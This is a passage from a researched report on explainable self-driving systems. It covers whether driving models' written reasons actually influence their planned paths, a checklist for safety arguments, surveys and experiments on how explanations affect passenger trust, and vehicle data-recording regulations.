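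For driving, though, neurons that combine related meanings are the dangerous ones. A red light and a stopped vehicle are both reasons for a planner to stop, so a neuron that responded to either might well count as having one meaning. A safety engineer would still need to know whether the car stops for the light when the road ahead is clear. Cammarata's results on size suggest that this kind of grouping would be common in small planners, where each neuron has to represent more concepts.

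If the argument holds for planners, engineers could study the planner's own neurons without training a second network. They would avoid reconstruction errors, and the list of neurons would stay the same until someone retrained the planner. They would still need to test for missed concepts and for effects on the path just as much. They might also have to look at neurons inside a layer, as Cammarata's group does, instead of the combined output of whole blocks of layers, which Gagvani and colleagues decomposed.

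In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering language models through their neurons works about as well as using trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A probe trained on good labels might therefore be better than neurons for a pedestrian alarm. All these studies cover language and image-recognition models rather than planners.

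### Driving models that write their reasons

Written reasons seem to avoid the problems with concept labels, because nobody has to work out what a feature means. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and produces a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 writes one sentence that links a manoeuvre to its cause, such as slowing down for a speed bump. A separate network then turns the language model's activations into a path. Other models write several steps of reasoning or answer a series of questions about the road.

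Unlike the last layer of a concept bottleneck, which receives only concept scores, the part of the model that plans the path can use more than the written text c. It can also use the camera images I, the car's recent motion e and other text inputs g, such as the route:

a = f(c, I, e, g)

The model can therefore produce a sensible path from I and e without using c. In some designs it can't use c at all. For example, the planner in the OmniDrive model doesn't receive the written reasoning.

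The training data can encourage this split between written reasons and driving. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a set of about 50,000 driving examples with written reasons. To produce the reasons, they gave GPT-4.1 the path that the human driver went on to take and told it to explain that path. A model trained on such examples learns to write plausible explanations of good driving, but nothing forces it to base its driving on them. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason, warns of the same risk. It adds that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, and that faster versions may keep the improvement in driving but lose the link between reason and path.

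### Taking the reasons away

Song and colleagues trained versions of a vision-language model with different inputs and tested them on nuPlan. The table gives planning scores over three seconds, where 100 is perfect. For the last row, they used the full model but replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene before the model generated its path.

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
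|---|---|---|
| Cameras, past motion and route, with written reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Same, without written reasons | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Same, without written reasons or cameras | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Cameras and written reasons, without the car's state, past motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| Full version with a contradictory decision inserted | 92.39 | 92.17 |

Neither the written reasons nor the cameras made a visible difference. Further trial-and-error training that rewarded accurate paths didn't help. In another test, the team mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion. In every sample they inspected by hand, the model still wrote correct reasons for turning one way while its path went the other way.

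These results count heavily against this kind of model, but they are partly due to the benchmark. A version without cameras can't detect a red light or a pedestrian, so its score of 92.54 shows that three seconds of nuPlan driving rarely require detecting either. On such a test, reasoning would add little to the score even if the model used it. The score can also stay the same when the planned path changes, since two different paths can be equally good.

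### Rewriting the reasons

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by measuring how far the path itself moved. They took four finished models, edited the reason each had written for a scene, and had each model produce its path from the edited text. One edit changed "nudge left" for a truck blocking the right to "nudge right" for a truck blocking the left.

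A model might react to any change of wording, so the team also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning and subtracted that effect:

effect of the edit = movement after the edit − movement after the paraphrase

If a path moves 0.7 metres after the edit and 0.2 metres after the paraphrase, the change in meaning accounts for 0.5 metres. For scale, the researchers measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The last column of the table shows how often the path ended on the side (left or right) named in the unedited reason.

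| Model and test set | Decision rewritten (m) | Reason deleted (m) | Cameras blanked (m) | Path matched stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.37 | 187 of 202 |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 | Too few cases |

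Reversing the decision in the written reasoning moved the path at most about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. For ORION, the reversal had no more effect than a paraphrase. The paths of AutoVLA and ORION moved more when the team deleted the text or replaced it with dots than when it reversed the decision, so both depended more on having some text than on what the text meant.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning of its written reason, yet it planned much the same path with the reason deleted. Evidence that a false reason can change the path therefore isn't enough to show that reasons normally influence it. The same limit applies to the evidence from Theodoridis and colleagues' test of the indicator direction.

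The last column may be unfair to the Alpamayo models. Their reasons often describe a small nudge within the lane, while the test measures which side of its starting line the car ends up on. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left and still finish on the right. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart at the median, so its reasons probably described real turns, which are easier to match. Still, the Alpamayo models' agreement of 46% and 49% means a passenger couldn't use the stated side to predict which side the car would finish on.

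A model can respond weakly to false reasons and still drive well. If a truck is blocking the right, a safe model should ignore a written instruction to go right. But in that case the images, not the sentence, determine how the car steers.

The written reasons matched the camera images fairly well. Manalu and colleagues erased the object a model had named, such as a stopped truck, from the images and ran the model again. None of the new reasons mentioned the missing object as if it were still there. But the planned path didn't always follow the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a nudge right to a nudge left, while its planned path stayed almost the same.

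Other tests on driving models found similar results. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) hid each input in turn and concluded that the path depends mainly on the images and past motion, and that the written reasoning is "functionally decorative". *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites a test in which small image changes altered Alpamayo-R1's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while its stated reasons stayed the same.

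Training may strengthen the link between a model's written reasons and its driving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) adds a reward for faithful reasoning to the usual reward for accurate paths. It trains on American driving scenarios and tests on about 20,000 German ones, using Google's Gemini to judge faithfulness. Gemini can detect when a reason and a path disagree, but their agreement doesn't show that the reason produced the path, so models trained this way should also be given the rewriting test.

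Language model developers also worry about relying on written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a recent Claude model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore put more effort into monitoring activations directly, and moved away from its older goal of breaking a model down completely into understandable parts.

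### Written reasons beside concept explanations

| | Written reason | Concept layer, as in CW-Net | Autoencoder feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The path can bypass it, and in tests it mostly does | Scoring can't bypass the numbers, but they can leak unnamed information | Researchers can test it by changing the feature, but other features may do the same job |
| Coverage | Anything the model can put into words | Only the concepts on the list | Whatever the autoencoder learned, much of it unnamed |
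| Ease of reading | A plain sentence | Names with percentages | An expert has to work out the name |

Written reasons are the easiest to read and can cover things nobody listed in advance, such as a mattress in the road. They are also the most likely to mislead, because a fluent sentence that gives a cause sounds like an account of what happened, even when it isn't. CW-Net's percentages are cruder and most of its alerts are false, but its scoring layer can't bypass the percentages.

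For a safety case, faithfulness should count for more than the other two. Engineers can work with an explanation that is hard to read, but one that had nothing to do with the decision will lead them to repair the wrong thing, however readable it is. Written reasons are still useful as descriptions of the scene. If Alpamayo-R1's reasons never mention a cyclist, the omission is worth investigating, as CW-Net's low cyclist score was.

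### Checks before a safety argument rests on a concept

A safety argument built on a concept has several links. When a pedestrian steps out, the feature must come on, the planner must choose a path that stops because of it, and the car must then stop. Each link needs its own evidence:

1. **Recognition.** Measure precision and recall for each concept on new drives and in new towns, and count partly hidden and unusual pedestrians separately. If a feature misses none of n independent pedestrians, its true miss rate could still be about 3/n. A claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 different pedestrians, not 3,000 frames of the same few.
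2. **Controls.** Repeat the procedure with random labels and on an untrained planner. If the results are nearly as good, they don't show that the planner learned the concept.
3. **Repetition.** Train the autoencoder or probe again from a different start, and an autoencoder also with a different number of features. The feature should reappear. Repeat this whenever engineers retrain the planner.
4. **Stability.** Add noise or change the lighting without changing what a driver should do. Under disturbances like these, more than half of the top concepts changed even in DRIVE, which Lai and colleagues trained to resist them.
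5. **Effect.** Take two images that differ only in the pedestrian. Keep the pedestrian in the picture, set the feature to its value from the empty road, and see whether the planner now drives on. It should do so far more often than after random changes of the same size. For a written reason, rewrite the sentence and compare the result with a paraphrase.
6. **Other causes.** If the car still stops with the feature removed, find out why. The cause may be another feature, leaked information, the path generator or a backup braking system, and the safety argument has to cover it.
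7. **Closed-loop driving.** Repeat the change in a simulator that responds to the car, and then on a track, to see whether the car really stops in time.

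## What explanations do for passengers' trust and public acceptance

Researchers often justify explanation methods by arguing that people will trust a self-driving car more if they know why it acts as it does. Surveys can show whether a lack of understanding deters people, and experiments can show whether explanations help.

### How the public regards self-driving cars

Most people in the United States and Britain would not feel comfortable riding in a self-driving car. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable and 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports YouGov polling from eight countries. In Britain 20% would feel comfortable, compared with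 31% in the United States and 43% in Singapore, the highest of the eight.

Self-driving cars have spread, but the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers' trust in fully self-driving cars fell over those years, as did their comfort with the idea of robotaxis. Trust rose only for systems that steer and control speed while a person stays in charge. Respondents watched a video about the levels of automation, and the results include only drivers who reported at least some understanding of them, so complete ignorance of the technology can't explain the fall.

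When surveys ask people what worries them, safety and reliability usually come first. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) surveyed 2,898 US vehicle owners, and the GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) surveyed 1,053 Londoners. But most questionnaires don't offer "I can't tell why it does things" as an answer. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a survey of 3,513 people in the UK, is an exception.

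| Survey | Leading concerns | Difficulty of understanding the car |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, UK | Unreliable 69%, unclear who is responsible for mistakes 66% | 57%, in third place |
| AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, US, full automation | Malfunction 81%, price 72%, hacking 68% | Not on the list |
| JD Power, US | Personal safety 60%, emergencies 58%, bad weather and heavy traffic 51% | Not among the concerns reported |
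| GLA, London | Unexpected situations 48%, collisions 41%, technical failure 39% | Not on the list |

The 57% figure shows that many people see the car's reasoning as a problem when asked about it. More people chose it than job losses (54%) or the fear that the cars would cause more accidents than human drivers (42%). But people could tick as many concerns as they liked, so the figure doesn't show how many would ride if they understood the car better. In London, where people could choose only three concerns, 1% picked "other". That number would probably be higher if not understanding the car were the main objection for many Londoners.

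The UK survey also found that 62% of people want AI decisions to come with an explanation, and only 8% think accuracy matters more than an explanation. This is weaker evidence about cars than it seems, because the question concerned AI decisions that affect people's lives in general. In the same survey, 65% said a right to appeal would make them more comfortable with AI. An explanation can help someone appeal a decision such as a loan refusal, but it can't serve that purpose for a passenger in a collision.

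Other worries have little to do with how the car works, so explaining why it braked would not address them. A survey of 4,631 US adults found that around 85% expected driverless cars to lead to job losses, according to KPBS (2026), although HealthDay (2026) dates the answers to late 2021. In the UK transport department's tracker, DfT (2025), 59% thought drivers would become lazy and pay less attention, and 57% disliked the loss of human control.

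### Understanding, trust and willingness to ride

Studies in this field measure several things that are easy to run together:

- **Understanding** is having an accurate mental model of the car. Researchers test it by asking people why the car stopped or what it would do if the scene changed.
- **Trust** is how far a person is willing to rely on the car, and studies usually measure it with a questionnaire.
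- **Justified trust** is trust that matches what the car can do, so measuring it requires a separate record of when the car fails.
- **Willingness to ride** is a choice, which also depends on price, convenience and what people think of the company.

People can come to understand vehicle automation better without trusting it more. JD Power found that the share of vehicle owners who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026, while its confidence index stayed at 39 out of 100. But knowing the definition of full automation is a shallow kind of understanding, and explaining why a car made a particular stop might affect trust differently.

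A good explanation can lower trust. Suppose a car stops correctly at 98 of 100 red lights and fails at two because low sun hides the light (the numbers are invented). A passenger who trusts the car at all 100 lights is wrong about two of them. An explanation that helps the passenger anticipate those two failures makes their trust more accurate but slightly lowers it. This would register as a decline on a trust questionnaire, where a soothing message that left the passenger confident at all 100 lights would score better. The driver's justified caution after seeing CW-Net's low cyclist score is a real example of an explanation lowering trust.

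### Telling a driver what the car is doing and why

*Why did my car just do that?* (2015) describes an early experiment in which Koo, Kwac and colleagues put 64 people in a driving simulator with an automatic braking function. Just before the car braked, some drivers heard what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and some heard neither.

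Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers preferred that message. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. A company that chose its messages by customer satisfaction would therefore have given only the reason, even though giving both led to safer driving.

The study split 64 people across four conditions, so each group was small. The drivers also still had to drive, so they could act on a warning about an obstacle. A robotaxi passenger can't act on the same warning, so it can only make them feel better or worse.

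The researchers wrote both the scene and the message explaining why the car braked, so the obstacle mentioned in the message was always present. The explanation did not have to be derived from a neural network.

### Passengers with nothing to control

Schneider and colleagues ran two studies of fully driverless rides. In *Explain Yourself!* (2021), people rode in a simulator and received explanations during the ride, afterwards in a phone app, or both. Unexplained behaviour left them with a negative experience. Explanations at either time made the experience roughly neutral, possibly because people felt more in control, but providing both had no detectable extra benefit. This improvement is useful to a robotaxi company, though a neutral experience is still far from one that makes people keen to ride.

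*Don't fail me!* (2023) tested what happens when a driverless car makes a mistake that isn't dangerous, such as misreading a defaced sign. In an online study, 113 people interacted with a simulated car that could answer questions. Another eight tried a version in which a person secretly played the car's assistant. More transparency improved people's experience and acceptance overall. After a failure, however, extra information could also make matters worse by drawing attention to the mistake. Schneider and colleagues call this an information dilemma.

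Passengers have the most reason to want an explanation after the car makes a mistake, which is also when the company has the most reason to avoid giving one. A company that measured only acceptance could end up explaining the car's smooth stops but not its odd ones.

In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) drove passengers on real roads and used a mixed-reality display to overlay explanations on the scene. The overlays showed what the car perceived, where its attention was, or both, and they appeared either all the time or only in risky situations. Showing what the car perceived improved passengers' trust, feeling of safety and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental effort.

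These overlays gave no reasons for the car's actions. They helped by showing passengers that the system had registered the pedestrian. This suggests that much of the benefit people attribute to explanation may come from reassurance that the car detects what is around it. A robotaxi can provide that by drawing its detected objects on a screen, without a concept layer or autoencoder. But detecting an object doesn't guarantee that the car will respond to it. In the CW-Net test, an overlay would have shown the cyclist and reassured the passenger even though the planner had no data about cyclists.

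A 2025 study by Avetisyan and colleagues, described in *Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), compared explanations by what they help a person grasp, at three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Explanations aimed at comprehension produced the highest trust in the situation, but they also took more mental effort. CW-Net's video study used the same three levels.

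### When the explanation is wrong

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives in which the car's explanations were sometimes wrong. Errors made people less comfortable relying on the car, less satisfied with the explanations and more inclined to want control. People also rated the car's driving ability lower, even though it drove the same way with or without errors in its explanations. These effects were stronger when the errors were more serious and when more harm was possible.

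Whether passengers are right to rate the driving lower after a wrong explanation depends on where the explanation comes from. If it reflects what the planner registered, then "stopping for a vehicle" on an empty road is a sign that the planner detected a vehicle that wasn't there, and passengers have reason to worry. If a separate language network wrote it, the mistake is only weak evidence of bad driving, but passengers cannot tell which kind of system they are riding in.

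The experiment also tested only errors that people could notice. Passengers can check an explanation against what they see on the street, but not against the planner's computation. When CW-Net falsely reported a stopped vehicle at a traffic cone, the report was useful to engineers, but on Kaufman's results it would have lowered passengers' confidence. If the car had stopped for the vehicle ahead while the light was also red, an explanation that named the red light would not have lowered their confidence, because they could not have noticed the error.

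Commercial pressure would therefore favour explanations that accurately describe the street over ones that accurately describe how the planner chose the path. The written reasons that Manalu and colleagues tested were already closer to the first kind, since they described the camera images fairly well but had little influence on the path.

CW-Net's frequent false alerts would be a problem in a robotaxi, because passengers could see for themselves that many of them were wrong.

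### Where the explanations came from

Most of these experiments simulated the explanations, so they measured how people respond to well-chosen messages rather than to a real controller's output.

| Study | Setting | Source of the explanation | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues, 2015 | Simulator | Written by the researchers | Driving, attitudes |
| Schneider and colleagues, 2021 | Simulator and phone app | Prepared for the simulated ride | Experience, feeling of safety and control |
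| Schneider and colleagues, 2023 | Online simulation, hidden human assistant | Prepared answers or a person | Experience, acceptance |
| Kim and colleagues, 2023 | Real vehicle on the road | Overlays of perception and attention, without reasons | Trust, safety, awareness, effort |
| Kaufman and colleagues, 2024 | Simulated drives | Written by the researchers, with deliberate errors | Comfort, reliance, confidence |
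| Kenny and colleagues, 2026 | Videos of real driving | Concept scores from a trained planner | Understanding and prediction |

CW-Net is the exception, but its large comparison used videos in which a person was driving, and it tested people's understanding of the car rather than their trust in it. None of these studies took explanations from the controller driving a car, showed them to its passengers, and measured whether the passengers' trust matched the car's failures.

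The wider literature has a similar gap. Rakotonirainy and colleagues cite a review of 59 studies which found that developers mostly decide what explanations contain, with little input from users, and rarely adapt them to the driving situation. To address this, they are analysing how 37 experienced drivers, including driving instructors, explain what they do on real roads, and turning the patterns into templates for a car's explanations. This should make the explanations sound natural, but it could also make the faithfulness problem worse, because a template taken from a driving instructor describes how the instructor decides, and a planner may decide quite differently.

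### Whether explanation raises acceptance

The experiments provide fair evidence that explanations improve how a ride feels. Both Schneider studies found this, as did Kim and colleagues on real roads. In the UK survey, a majority of respondents listed difficulty understanding the car as a concern. JD Power's Lisa Boor says consumers need to see, among other things, clear communication about what the car is doing. Unexplained stops are unpleasant, and a short message explaining them is easy to provide.

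But everyone in those experiments had already agreed to take part in a real or simulated ride. The public's reluctance begins before the ride, and people who won't get in a self-driving car won't see an explanation on its dashboard.

A first ride seems to have a larger effect. Among US adults who had been in a driverless car, 40% told Pew Research Center that they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, against 5% of those who hadn't. Roughly 250 people, or 5% of the sample, had taken a ride, but the gap is far too large to be sampling error. Much of it could still come from selection, because people who are already comfortable with the idea are more likely to book a robotaxi.

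A survey by Cox Automotive, a car-industry company, partly avoids this problem by asking riders whether they had changed their minds. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83% said their perception improved after a ride. These riders had also chosen to ride, and those who liked it may remember being more doubtful beforehand than they were. Cox's sample also looks unusual. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 18% had used a robotaxi, more than three times Pew's figure from earlier in the year.

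Living among self-driving cars may also make people more accepting of them. In a poll of 1,077 registered voters in San Francisco, where robotaxis are common, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing and 18% reacted negatively, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. San Francisco differs from the rest of the country in many other ways, so exposure can't fully explain the result. Still, these voters mostly got used to the cars without any explanation of individual decisions beyond what a passenger screen shows.

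The evidence on safety records is mixed. Among people who had never ridden in a robotaxi, 64% told Cox they would want the car to be significantly safer than a human driver. But in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 US adults, 61% said a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in, and 11% said a driverless car was. A good safety record could therefore change minds, if people hear about it and believe it.

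Safety alone wouldn't persuade everyone. CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* describes a US poll in which 42% stayed opposed when told to assume that the cars were 100% safe. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* says the poll surveyed 2,081 people in March 2026. Some respondents may not have believed the premise. But if two in five people would refuse a perfectly safe car, an explanation that convinced them it was safe wouldn't get them to ride in it. Similarly, 85% of 1,000 British adults told YouGov that they would choose a human taxi driver if price and convenience were the same.

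People do seem to distinguish between companies once they have seen the cars. A Texas poll by an advocacy group, reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*, found that 36% of people in Austin considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. But Austin also had the largest share of people, 73%, who said Tesla should not operate its robotaxi service until it could show that the service was safe. The group wants stricter rules, and its questions may have encouraged that answer. If the pattern is real, it seems to be better evidence of justified trust than a general increase in acceptance would be.

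### Too many messages, and trust that the car hasn't earned

Explaining every action could annoy passengers or distract supervising drivers. Rakotonirainy and colleagues argue that drivers prefer explanations only in critical conditions because constant ones increase mental effort, but they overstate the result of the road study by Kim and colleagues that they cite for this. Kim and colleagues found that showing what the car perceived added no mental burden, and they suggested using traffic risk to time the display, particularly for passengers who feel overwhelmed. Both claims could hold for different designs, because a picture on a screen is very different from a voice that announces every braking manoeuvre.

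Timing explanations by risk also doesn't account for what the driver has already seen. When a car slows for a pedestrian, the message "pedestrian ahead" is a nuisance to a driver who is watching the pedestrian, but it could prevent a dangerous override by one who isn't aware of them. Rakotonirainy and colleagues propose tracking the driver's gaze and explaining only what the driver has missed. They also propose giving novices fuller explanations than experts, and giving fewer explanations once a driver has met the same behaviour many times. The proposal is sensible but hasn't yet been tested as a whole. Drivers can look at something without registering it, so a system that relies on gaze could withhold a message they need.

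The more serious objection is that an explanation can raise trust even if it contains no information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this with a food recommendation app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people received real explanations, empty ones that only sounded like reasons, or none. People trusted the app about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. The study was small and nobody's safety depended on the app, so the effect may be weaker in a car, where people can watch the road. But a passenger often can't check a statement such as "slowing because of traffic conditions", which would be true of almost any stop.

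Unearned trust is dangerous in a supervising driver because it delays a takeover. It does less direct harm to a robotaxi passenger, who has nothing to take over. But it harms everyone later if public confidence is based on fluent messages and a crash shows that the messages had nothing to do with the driving.

### What different people need to know

Most of the trouble with explanations comes from expecting one to serve everybody. If a car brakes hard on an empty road, for example, the people with an interest in the event need to decide different things at different times.

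| Person | Decision | Useful information | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Whether to worry, ask for help or ride again | What the car registered and what it will do next | Seconds |
| Supervising driver | Whether to take over | What the car may have missed or misread | Seconds, ideally before the hazard |
| Engineer | What to repair | The cause inside the controller, confirmed by changing it | Days |
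| Crash investigator | What happened and why | Time-stamped inputs, outputs and software version | Weeks, using data saved at the time |
| Regulator | Whether the cars may operate | Failure rates and the evidence behind the safety argument | Before approval and throughout service |

A rough explanation is enough for passengers, as long as it is true. Rakotonirainy and colleagues distinguish unexpected behaviour by the car from an unexpected object on the road, such as a mattress on a motorway. A passenger surprised by the car's behaviour wants to know what it reacted to, while one who has already seen the mattress wants to know what the car will do about it.

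Supervising drivers need warnings more than reassurance. They need to know when the controller is missing a relevant concept, and an explanation that lists only the reasons for the current action will leave that out. If the controller has missed a cyclist ahead, the explanation "following lane" doesn't help the driver, even if it is completely faithful.

Engineers have time to work with unnamed features and to repeat a test after changing one. They are the only group for whom the methods in the earlier sections clearly work already, at least for suggesting what to investigate.

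To find out whether a planner registered a red light, crash investigators would need the car to have stored either the planner's activations or everything required to compute them again: the sensor data, the route, the recent motion and the exact version of the network. The activations needn't take up much space. In the simple planner built by Gagvani and colleagues, the choice of path depends on 384 numbers. At four bytes each and ten readings a second, 30 seconds of them would occupy about 0.46 megabytes, less than many phone photographs. Production planners are larger, but lack of storage is unlikely to prevent cars from recording their activations.

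Regulators have less use for any single explanation. California's motor vehicle department could ban Waymo from freeways because its cars had entered work zones, without knowing which concept had failed. The cause becomes relevant when a company says it has fixed the problem and asks to return, because the regulator must then judge whether the fix covers work zones that look different from those tested. In the Texas poll, between 80% and 83% of people wanted companies to report all collisions to government agencies. They were asking for records of what the cars do rather than explanations of why they do it.

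### What vehicle rules require

The main vehicle rules require cars to record events, but none of the rules described here requires a car to explain to passengers or investigators why its planner chose a path.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on certain roads and prompts the driver to take over when necessary. It requires a data storage system that records the times when lane keeping switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. These records can show whether the person or the car was driving, but not whether the car braked for a light or for the vehicle ahead.

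European Union law requires new cars to carry an event data recorder, which saves measurements such as speed and braking from just before and during a crash. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles also require records of the automated system's operation and safety reports from manufacturers once the vehicles are in service. The EU's AI Act includes a right to an explanation, but only for decisions in listed high-risk uses, such as credit and employment. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to vehicles covered by the EU's approval rules. Lawmakers are instead supposed to take those requirements into account when they update the vehicle rules.

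Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases its standard on behaviour, with safety principles that must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also lets ministers require companies to collect and share data, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. The Act itself doesn't require companies to save activations or explanations, so how much inspectors can learn about why a planner acted as it did will depend on the detailed data requirements.

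The US federal road safety agency has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Federal rules also specify what an event data recorder must save if a car has one. California requires autonomous vehicles to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, which could let engineers replay the scene if the company has kept the matching software. Texas requires less detail. Under a 2025 law, companies need state authorisation but can certify in writing that their vehicles meet the conditions, including having the required recording device, according to FOX 7 Austin.
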